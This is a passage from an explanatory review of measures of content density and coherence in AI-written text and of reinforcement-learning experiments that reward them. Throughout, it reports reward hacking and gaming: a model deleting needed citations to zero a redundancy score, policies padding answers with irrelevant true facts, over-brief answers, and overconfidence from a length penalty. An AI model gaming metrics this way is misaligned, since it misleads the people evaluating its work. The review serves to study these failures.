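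ETS responded by building a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated 106,239 BABEL essays, most of which got a 4 or 5 from the 2014 version of e-rater. A 2016 version that included a feature for discourse coherence lowered many of these scores on three of the five essay tasks but changed little on the other two. The researchers then trained a classifier on BABEL essays and on students' essays with similar e-rater scores, and it correctly classified all 41,260 essays held out from training.

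They next ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged about 0.02% of them. The paper's abstract gives the total as 76, but that is the number for one task, and the figures for all five add up to 90. Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or no score. It is unlikely that any of the students had used BABEL, so the flags probably identified poor essays rather than generated ones. ETS later obtained a patent on the method, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

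Perfect accuracy on BABEL essays doesn't mean that the classifier can recognise nonsense in general. BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its essays' scores on e-rater's measure of word rarity didn't overlap with the students' scores at all. Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because nobody can run BABEL in an exam hall. Students can still memorise long words and inflate their essays, and he expects the detector to miss that. Cahill and colleagues accept that BABEL is an extreme case and that essays with only some nonsense might be harder to detect.

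They also tried a more general measure, the average cosine between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower than students' essays on average in all five tasks. The two groups' scores barely overlapped on four tasks, but overlapped considerably on the fifth, where students compared arguments from two sources. The measure works because the words in a BABEL essay are mostly unrelated. It would not help detect padding in a language model's answer, where the words are usually related.

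### What an AUROC of 0.68 means in use

An AUROC has to be converted into numbers of correct and mistaken flags before a developer can decide whether to use a measure. Suppose that the scores of good and bad texts follow two normal curves of the same width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.68 gives a $d$ of about 0.66. If the developer puts the threshold halfway between the two means, the measure flags $\Phi(d/2)$, or 63%, of the bad texts and 37% of the good ones.

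How many of the flags are right also depends on how common bad texts are. If a share $q$ of texts are bad, the measure flags a share $t$ of the bad ones and a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{qt}{qt+(1-q)f}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 texts. The strict threshold flags only 5% of good texts.

| Bad texts | Threshold | Bad texts flagged | Good texts flagged | Flags that are right |
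|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Halfway | 2,204 of 3,500 | 2,408 of 6,500 | 48% |
| 10% | Halfway | 630 of 1,000 | 3,334 of 9,000 | 16% |
| 35% | Strict | 569 of 3,500 | 325 of 6,500 | 64% |
| 10% | Strict | 163 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 27% |

The first row is close to Shaib and colleagues' study, where editors called about 35% of texts slop. Even there, more than half of the flags would be wrong, and if one text in ten is bad, five out of six would be. A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be right, but the measure then misses 84% of the bad texts.

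Real scores don't always follow normal curves. Oh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.854, and the same assumptions predict that they would catch 44% of the AI papers while flagging 5% of the human ones, but they caught only 27%. Binoculars, an existing detector of AI text, had an AUROC of 0.683 and caught 24%, more than the predicted 17%. Anyone who plans to act on individual flags should measure the error rates at the threshold they will use.

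A measure that is too weak to judge single texts can still detect a difference between two large sets of them, because random errors tend to average out. Suppose 35% of the answers from a model's old version are bad, compared with 55% from its new version. With an AUROC of 0.68, about 1,000 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between their average scores. If the new version's share were only 45%, it would take about 4,000 from each. These figures assume that no other difference between the versions affects the scores. If a change in formatting also raised the scores, collecting more answers would not remove that error.

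### A protocol for a check

A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model pads its answers more than the old one could run a check in six steps:

1. Choose one kind of writing, such as explanations for beginners, and collect good answers of various lengths. Readers who know the subject should confirm that the answers are correct, relevant and free of padding.
2. Make two rewrites of each answer that keep all its facts, one condensed and one padded. The original should also go through a neutral rewrite, for the same reason that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote its answers twice, so that side effects of rewriting don't give the versions away.
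3. Have readers who don't know which version is which confirm that the facts are the same.
4. Score every version, and reject any measure that doesn't usually rank the condensed version as densest and the padded version as least dense.
5. Set a threshold for this kind of writing that flags a small, known share of the good answers.
6. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts and compare their results.

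The condensed rewrites have a precedent in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, which gives each prompt a minimal sufficient answer and counts how many extra characters a model uses. Without such a baseline, a character count would penalise necessary content as well as padding.

The fourth step can rule out a measure quickly. A condensed version of Answer A is "Yeast eats dough sugar, releasing carbon dioxide that gluten traps", and the padded version is the earlier one with "hungry", "busily", "sweet" and "soft" added.

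| Measure | Condensed (10 words) | Original (13 words) | Padded (17 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per word | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Propositional density, simple count | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Content words per function word | 9.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Claims per word ranks the three versions correctly. Propositional density reverses that order, and the ratio of content words to function words ranks the condensed version first but the padded version above the original. One example is weak evidence, but a few hundred would show whether the pattern holds.

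A plain word count would also pass this test, because the padded version is always the longest. The developer therefore needs two more kinds of rewrite. The first is longer because it adds relevant facts, like the version of Answer A that goes on to describe the oven, and it shouldn't score much worse than the original. The second is as long as the original but vaguer, like the version that says only that yeast makes "a gas", and it should score clearly worse. The developer should also test the measure on unedited answers, since rewrites by a single model may share a style that makes them unusually easy to recognise.

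Each kind of writing needs its own threshold, because a good short story may contain far fewer verifiable claims than good non-fiction. Each threshold also needs to be set from a large enough sample of good answers. If a developer has 100 good answers and wants to flag 5% of them, the threshold depends on just five answers. With 400, the margin of error on that 5% is about two percentage points in either direction.

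The final comparison should report length, relevance and correctness beside density. Some density scores mostly reflect length, as *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* found with its keyword measure. A dense answer would also pass a density check even if it were off topic (about wine, for example) or wrong (claiming that yeast releases carbon monoxide). AI judges can help to rate relevance, but the developer should first compare their ratings with those of the kind of reader the answers are for, since Narayanan found that a judge's ratings can match those of one group of people and not another.

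Rankings of models can be uncertain. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) ranked 18 models using 19,928 responses, with up to ten from each model for each of 112 tasks. They scored excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock phrases, but not density, relevance or coherence. When they resampled the tasks to estimate the uncertainty, only the rank of Mistral Large, which had the worst score, was certain. The order also changed with the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest (best) scores on emails (20.3) and workplace chat (13.5), but it scored 40.4 on social media posts.

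A few extreme answers can also distort an average. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for excess length, although its typical answer was well within the limit. Much of that score came from three replies of more than 2,100 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. Reporting the median and the share of answers above the threshold would reveal such cases. Roongta and colleagues also advise treating a score as applying to one version of a model with particular settings, and rerunning the test whenever the provider changes the model.

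Developers should not show the scores to the model they are checking, because it can improve them without improving the text. Oh and colleagues told a model what faults their measures had found in papers and asked it to revise the text. In one paper, it reduced the redundancy score to zero by removing a repeated sentence together with four citations that the argument needed. In another, it improved the score by filling the conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which did not support a claim.

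## What happens when models are trained on content and coherence measures

A model trained on a measure has many more chances to exploit it than one that sees its scores only once, as in Oh and colleagues' test. In published experiments, models rewarded for stating more true claims or organising their text more visibly have learned to do so, some by drifting away from the question or adding headings.

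### A bonus for propositional density

Suppose a developer tries to discourage empty answers by adding each answer's raw propositional density to its reward. Answer A, about yeast and gluten, has a density of 0.38, and the empty Answer B has a density of 0.74. The bonus raises B's reward by about 0.35 more than A's, so B ends up with the higher reward if A's original lead was smaller than that.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
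|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Density bonus | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Total reward | 1.88 | 1.94 |

Without the bonus, A leads by 0.30, which means raters choose it about 57% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original model wrote both answers equally often, the best policy writes A about 20 times for every B. With the bonus, it writes B about 1.7 times for every A. A would keep its lead only if raters preferred it at least 59% of the time.

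The policy would go beyond B, because each extra "truly" or "deeply" raises the density. Penalising density instead would also fail, because the highest-scoring answer would then be something like "Yeast, sugar, dough, carbon dioxide, gluten", which contains no propositions by the simple count.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on propositional density. Some rewards have similar names but measure something else. The "Semantic Density Reward" in *LambdaPO* (2026), for example, measures how much of a known solution's wording reappears in the same order in the model's reasoning.

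A bonus for claims per word would at least correctly favour A, which scores 0.23, over B, which scores 0.05. But "Bread exists. Yeast lives. Gluten stretches." would score 0.50, with three true claims in six words, and it doesn't explain why dough rises. Researchers who train models on claim-based measures have to guard against this kind of shortcut.

### Rewarding true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, wanted a model to make fewer false statements in long answers without leaving out detail or changing the subject. They checked claims against search results using a version of VeriScore that takes under five seconds per answer, fast enough to run during training. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, its reward is

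$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to a reference}].$$

The first term is approximately factual precision. The second rewards detail, with each additional supported claim adding less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if an AI judge rates the answer above one from the original model, considering both relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

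The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly favours answers with more claims. Answer A makes three true claims, so its first term is 3/4, or 0.75. If Answer B's one trivial claim counts, its first term is 1/2, or 0.50, even though both answers have perfect precision.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts. They then had it write four answers to each of about 4,000 other prompts, and trained it to be more likely to produce those with above-average rewards.

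The test questions came from six sets: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hard versions of Factory and FactBench. They included requests for biographies, real users' instructions, and prompts chosen because models tend to answer them inaccurately. The table gives averages over all six sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

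| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
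| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the model made more supported claims and less than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. The detail bonus further raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Precision probably rose because general statements are easier to get right.

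An early version of the model showed this when asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered to discuss immigration law instead and gave a long list of facts about it. The facts are specific and true, but they are padding because they don't answer the question. A program that checks claims without taking the question into account cannot detect this.

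Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance judgement raised the win rate to 54.4% but slightly lowered precision. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which uses only two of the three parts of their reward, as their main model. It still made 23% more supported claims than the original model. Its win rate ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on the hard version of Factory.

The last row of the table shows how a policy can gain reward from irrelevant detail even with a relevance check in place. Compared with the main model, this policy made 15.2 more supported claims, which adds about 0.04 to the reward when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Its lower win rate subtracts only about 0.01, since each win adds 0.1, and its lower precision subtracts about another 0.01. These figures are approximate, partly because different judges decided the wins in training and in testing.

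The relevance check relies on an AI judge. In training, the original 8-billion-parameter model compared each new answer with one of its own, so the policy could have learned to exploit that model's biases. GPT-4o's verdicts are some evidence that the policy did more than this, but GPT-4o may share some of those biases, including any bias toward longer answers. Chen and colleagues had no human readers check the results, because of the cost.

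*IdeaScientist* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, tried a reward based on comparisons by an AI judge. The answers became longer and more elaborate, the average reward jumped to about 0.83, and training then repeatedly collapsed. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by making a win in their judge's comparisons worth only 0.1, while the precision term can be worth almost 1.

### Paying for more claims

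Chen and colleagues' detail bonus counts only claims that search results support. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tried a bonus that counts every claim, and it made answers less accurate.

Their main reward for long answers is

$$R=f_{\text{claim}}-0.2\,p_{\text{format}}-0.2\,p_{\text{density}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if a reference text supports every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise. The format penalty covers faults such as garbled text and meaningless repetition. An AI judge sets the "information density" penalty at 0 if the answer is rich and comprehensive, 0.5 if it includes some extra relevant information, and 1 if it answers the question without extra detail.

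Despite its name, this penalty measures the amount of information instead of its density. Answer A would probably receive the full penalty because it ends once it has explained why dough rises. A much longer answer could avoid the penalty even if it used three times as many words as it needed.

The incentive to add detail is also weak. A short answer that is certain to be correct scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a comprehensive one scores 1 if every claim is correct and 0 otherwise. The comprehensive answer therefore has a higher expected score only if the chance that all its claims are correct exceeds 80%. If it adds ten claims that are each 97% likely to be correct, that chance is only 74%.

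The trained models did make fewer claims. The table shows the results for a version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained to summarise its reasoning for the evaluator. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
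| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On biographies, the model cut mostly false claims and gave more correct ones, even though it learned to refuse about 30% of requests. On the supplied documents, it lost almost half of its correct claims. Some of those claims may have been unnecessary, but the study did not measure which facts readers needed.

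Wang and colleagues describe overly brief and uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments. They tried two other ways to prevent it:

- **Informative win rate:** An AI judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded it if it was more informative, ignoring accuracy. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept preferring the new model's shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. If so, almost every answer earned the reward, which left the policy little reason to add more.
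- **Claim count:** The reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers did grow longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

They published these comparisons only as graphs, so the exact effect sizes are unclear. The claim count probably did more harm than Chen and colleagues' bonus because it rewarded invented claims as much as true ones. The rest of the reward penalised false claims, but the penalty was the same for one error as for many.

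Rewarding a model for the number of claims it makes does not always lower a judge's rating of its answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The table shows the results on LongFact, where full recall requires 64 supported claims.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
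| None (starting model) | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
| Factual precision (FActScore) | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% |
| Factual precision and number of claims | 0.652 | 0.757 | 70.3% |
| Their own method | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% |

Adding the claim count more than doubled the win rate, while Chen and colleagues' detail bonus lowered it. The studies used different models, rewards and judging set-ups, so the reason is hard to identify. The precision reward may have left this model's answers short of useful detail, or the judge may have liked longer answers. Precision fell slightly on LongFact and more sharply on a set of questions based on Wikipedia, from 0.647 to 0.568.

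Li and colleagues' own method rewards particular facts instead of a total count. Before training, they had the original model answer each question eight times, extracted its claims and kept those that Wikipedia supported. They then removed duplicates and unimportant facts to make a checklist. During training, the model receives one reward for covering the checklist and another for not contradicting it. A separate model scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

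Like semantic idea density, this method uses a list of expected content, but here a program writes the list. In an answer about Leon Wildes, facts about immigration law would raise the checklist score only if they were on the list. They could still raise the truth score, which averages over all claims, relevant or not.

The truth score and the checklist rewards were both necessary. In a version trained from a model without prior fine-tuning, the truth score alone reduced recall on the Wikipedia questions from 0.661 to 0.369, and the win rate on LongFact was 36.8%. The checklist rewards alone produced a 95.0% win rate on LongFact, but precision was slightly lower than before training. The combination Li and colleagues preferred had a 94.6% win rate and higher precision than the original model on every test. Its checklist can contain only facts that the original model could already produce,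 so an important fact missing from that model's output earns no credit.

### Rewarding discourse structure

The most developed experiment on coherence is in *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write essays using two different rewards.

The first reward, called surface-level, is the average of three scores from a larger language model. The model scores an essay's logical flow, its organisation from general ideas to details, and the balance between its points.

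For the second, graph-level reward, a parser uses rhetorical structure theory to turn the essay into trees, and a program counts recurring patterns, called motifs, in those trees. A classifier uses the text and the motif counts to estimate whether a person or a model wrote the essay, and the policy gets a higher reward when the classifier rates its essay as more likely to be human-written.

Training usually gives a model its whole reward at the last token, which makes it hard to learn which parts of a long essay helped. Kim and colleagues therefore gave extra reward to the tokens in motifs that are more typical of human writing than of AI text. In their illustration, each motif adds 0.5 in total, divided equally among its units, so each unit earns 1/6 in a three-unit motif and 1/4 in a two-unit motif. The classifier's reward for the whole essay is 0.85, so two motifs would add more than that.

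They also reduced the reward for essays shorter than the requested length $L_d$. If an essay's actual length is $L_r$ and its original score is $S_o$, the adjusted score is

$$S_n=S_o\left[1-\alpha\max\left(0,\frac{L_d-L_r}{L_d}\right)\right].$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, a model that ran out of content after 700 of 1,000 requested tokens would lose 30% of its reward by stopping there. It could avoid that loss by padding the essay to 1,000 tokens, provided the padding did not lower the original score.

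Kim and colleagues compared the models trained on structure with the original model and with a version trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o judged essays written for 1,000 prompts and generally preferred those from the models trained on structure, with the graph-level reward giving the larger improvement. The models also summarised long US government reports. Their ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with summaries by experts, were 53.2 for the original model, 53.3 after ordinary training, 55.5 with the surface-level reward and 55.9 with the graph-level one.

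The study's results on summaries come closest to measuring substance. They suggest that the models included slightly more of what experts considered worth mentioning, but shared words don't show that the facts were correct. Kim and colleagues did not count facts or claims in the essays, so GPT-4o's preference could reflect better arguments or just a tidier presentation.

The reported changes are mostly in form. After training with the surface-level reward, the model used more connectives, such as "therefore" and "moreover", and more section headings, such as "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". It also used more Joint relations, the label in rhetorical structure theory for units with no more specific connection. An essay could have all of these features and still have little content, for example if its only claim were that rising dough depends on many factors.

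Neither reward measures quality directly. The surface-level judge's scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.37 to 0.47 on a set of student essays. The graph-level reward measures resemblance to human writing, which can also be empty. The two rewards had little or no correlation with each other in the trained models' essays, so a model can do well on one type of structure but not the other.

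### Keeping coherence out of the reward

In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) deliberately left coherence scores out of the reward for a system that edits essays by inserting, deleting or replacing short stretches of text. The system is rewarded for readability, correct grammar and low perplexity, which means wording to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. They measured coherence as the cosine similarity of neighbouring sentences and used it only to evaluate the finished essays.

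They argued that a policy could raise this similarity by adding redundant phrases such as "Furthermore, in addition" or by repeating key words. The bread dough examples showed the same weakness.

Coherence was not part of the reward, but the average cosine similarity between neighbouring sentences still rose from 0.612 to 0.724 across 350 essays. Human ratings of coherence rose from 2.8 to 4.4 out of 5. These results are better evidence of improvement than the same scores would be if the policy had been rewarded for them. They don't rule out side effects, though, because rewarding predictable wording could make neighbouring sentences more alike without connecting their ideas any better.

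The rewards that Parkar and colleagues did use also needed a safeguard. They measured readability with the Flesch formula:

$$\text{reading ease}=206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

Answer A has 13 words and 20 syllables, so its score is about 63. Cutting everything after "Yeast eats sugar in the dough" leaves six words and seven syllables and raises the score to about 102. The sentence is much easier to read, but it no longer mentions the gas that makes the dough rise.

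To prevent such cuts, Parkar and colleagues penalised edits that changed the meaning of a paragraph too much, as measured by the cosine between its embeddings before and after the edit. A further penalty applied if an edit made the paragraph much shorter. They tested what happened without the meaning penalty:

| Result | With the meaning penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reading ease | 10.1 | 14.2 |
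| Similarity to the original meaning | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Length compared with the original | 97% | 55% |

The policy improved readability by deleting almost half of the text. A reward meant to remove padding could fail in the same way, since deleting is easier than judging which words matter. The meaning penalty works here because the system starts from an existing essay, but when a model writes a new answer, there is no original to compare it with. The penalty would also preserve any padding in the original essay.

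### Reasoning with a checkable answer

Density rewards have a better safeguard in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) used token entropy, which is high when a model is unsure how to continue, to train models to reason in fewer words. They found that average entropy tended to fall faster, and to a lower level, in correct reasoning than in incorrect.

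To turn this pattern into a reward, they divide the reasoning into $T$ parts and calculate the average entropy $H_t$ of each. They then replace each value with the highest value from that point onwards and average the results:

$$R_{\text{quality}}=1-\frac{1}{T\log 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(H_t,\dots,H_T).$$

Dividing by $\log 20$ rescales the result because entropy is calculated from the 20 most likely tokens. If three parts have entropies of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, in that order, the highest values from each part onward are also 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and the reward is 0.77. If the order is reversed, the highest value from each part onward is always 1.2, and the reward falls to 0.60. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when its entropy falls early and stays low.

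Wei and colleagues multiply this reward by a factor that favours answers shorter than the average for the same problem. Most importantly, they give no reward if the final answer is wrong. *SmartThinker* (2025), which puts more pressure on low-density steps to be short, also rewards only correct answers.

The table shows averages over three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate science questions.

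| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.5% → 50.8% | 11,100 → 7,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1% → 72.2% | 8,500 → 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% → 78.1% | 8,900 → 4,200 |

Part of the gain came from finishing within the token limit. The smallest model solved 27.6% of the problems it had previously got wrong, and in almost all of these it had originally reached its 16,384-token limit without giving an answer. Other methods of shortening the reasoning also improved accuracy in many cases, so the entropy reward accounts for only some of the improvement.

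Entropy could not replace the answer check. When Wei and colleagues tested whether a drop in entropy could distinguish a correct step from a model's first mistake, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Even with the answer check, too much pressure to be brief lowered accuracy. Moderate settings reached 57–60% on the validation problems, but the strongest ended at about 37%, with very short reasoning.

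The answer check makes that failure easy to notice, because a model that leaves out a necessary step tends to get more answers wrong. It also limits how much the policy can gain from confident but empty reasoning. An explanation of why dough rises has no final number to check, and low entropy would be a poor sign of substance there because clichés also have low entropy.

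## Why correcting one bias in a reward can strengthen another

A developer who already has a reward model can use a content measure to correct it instead of rewarding content directly. If the reward model overvalues length, for example, the developer can subtract a penalty from its score or edit the model so that it responds less to length. Either correction can look successful on test answers and still make a trained policy worse, because the policy may learn to produce other features that the reward model overvalues.

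### Subtracting a penalty

The simpler correction subtracts a multiple of some feature $f$ from the reward model's score $R$:

$$R'(y)=R(y)-\lambda f(y).$$

To discourage padding, $f$ could be the answer's length or the share of its sentences that contain no claims. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. If $f$ is length, the formula penalizes the tenth word as much as the thousandth, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward.

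Training can control length without making answers worse. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 77.2 to 92.8. But *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes reasoning models perform worse.

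### Removing a direction from the reward model

The other correction edits the reward model's internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. The model's last step is a weighted sum of these numbers, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, plus a constant. To find the direction that tracks length, *One Bias After Another* averages $\mathbf{h}$ over verbose correct answers, subtracts the average over concise ones, and scales the difference to length 1. Calling this direction $\mathbf{p}$, the correction is

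$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, the correction removes the entire component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$. Suppose $\mathbf{h}$ has two numbers, the first of which tracks length, and the weights are 0.5 and 1. A short answer with $\mathbf{h}=(3,4)$ scores 5.5 and a long one with $\mathbf{h}=(5,4)$ scores 6.5. After the correction, both score 4. If the first number also tracked useful detail, the correction would remove that information too.

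The researchers then kept the correction in place and repeated their test on school maths problems, in which reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, verbose ones 477 and incorrect ones 184.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
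| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction reduced the four newer models' penalty on verbose solutions with almost no loss on concise ones. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant, however. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, which suggests that it had been choosing them for their length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

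On RewardBench2, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores already rose with length, and the same edit increased the rank correlation between score and length from 0.369 to 0.441. Longer answers there may have been better, but an edit that removes a penalty on maths solutions can evidently strengthen a preference for length elsewhere.

Other biases were harder to remove. The models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases where they could identify the right answer unprompted. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement as well. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but it also accepted right suggestions less often when it had been wrong (16.8%, down from 57.0%). Scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The researchers consider this bias too entangled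 with content for a simple correction.

The reward models also penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a direction for uncertainty almost eliminated this penalty, but correcting only for length would leave it in place.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when a policy trains on a reward with only its length bias corrected. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the last model in the table above. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and GRPO, a training method that favours answers with above-average rewards for the same prompt. The reward was

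$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs with different random seeds at each setting. At the strongest setting, cutting ten tokens adds 0.8 to the reward, enough to turn an even choice into a 69% preference.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
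| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The policy became more confident but less accurate, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that correcting one flaw in the reward shifts optimization toward another.

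The experiment shows the harm more clearly than the mechanism. This reward model already penalized hedging when $\lambda$ was 0, yet confidence did not rise at that setting. Caveats make answers longer, so the policy may have learned to drop them for brevity, and that habit may have carried over to the confidence it stated. The rise in confidence also may not have caused the fall in accuracy, because a policy under pressure to be brief may stop reasoning through the question before answering. Repeating the experiment with a reward model already corrected for hedging would help to separate these explanations. Testing other models would also be useful, since the experiment used one small policy and one reward model.

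### Why the correction stops fitting

Lamparth and colleagues base their general argument on the fact that surface features are correlated. Among 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

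Developers fit the correction to a particular set of answers. In the simplest case, they approximate the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence, and subtract the part due to length. This makes the weight on length exactly zero for those answers, so a test of length bias on the same answers will always pass.

Training then moves the policy towards answers that score well under the corrected reward. Features may be correlated differently in these answers than in the ones used to fit the correction, so the correction may become too weak or too strong. The correction also leaves the reward's other biases in place.

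*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how a policy can exploit what remains in a reward after a correction. The researchers fitted a curve to the reward's length bias and trained four policies, subtracting a different share of the curve from the reward for each. From the weakest correction to the strongest, answer length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The uncorrected reward favoured short answers, but the full correction made the policy write longer ones instead of removing the pressure on length.

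### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature did. A feature is irrelevant if it adds no information about quality once you know the prompt and the other features.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
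|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class their length penalty as harmful substitution. They also describe corrections whose results depend on which answers the developer used to fit them, such as answers rated by people or answers rated by AI judges.

Their main theorem is that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, correction and test answers are the same, so any such test gives the same result in all four.

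Suppose the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The table shows the effect on the trained policy when $\beta$ is 1, each feature is measured in standard deviations, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
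| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

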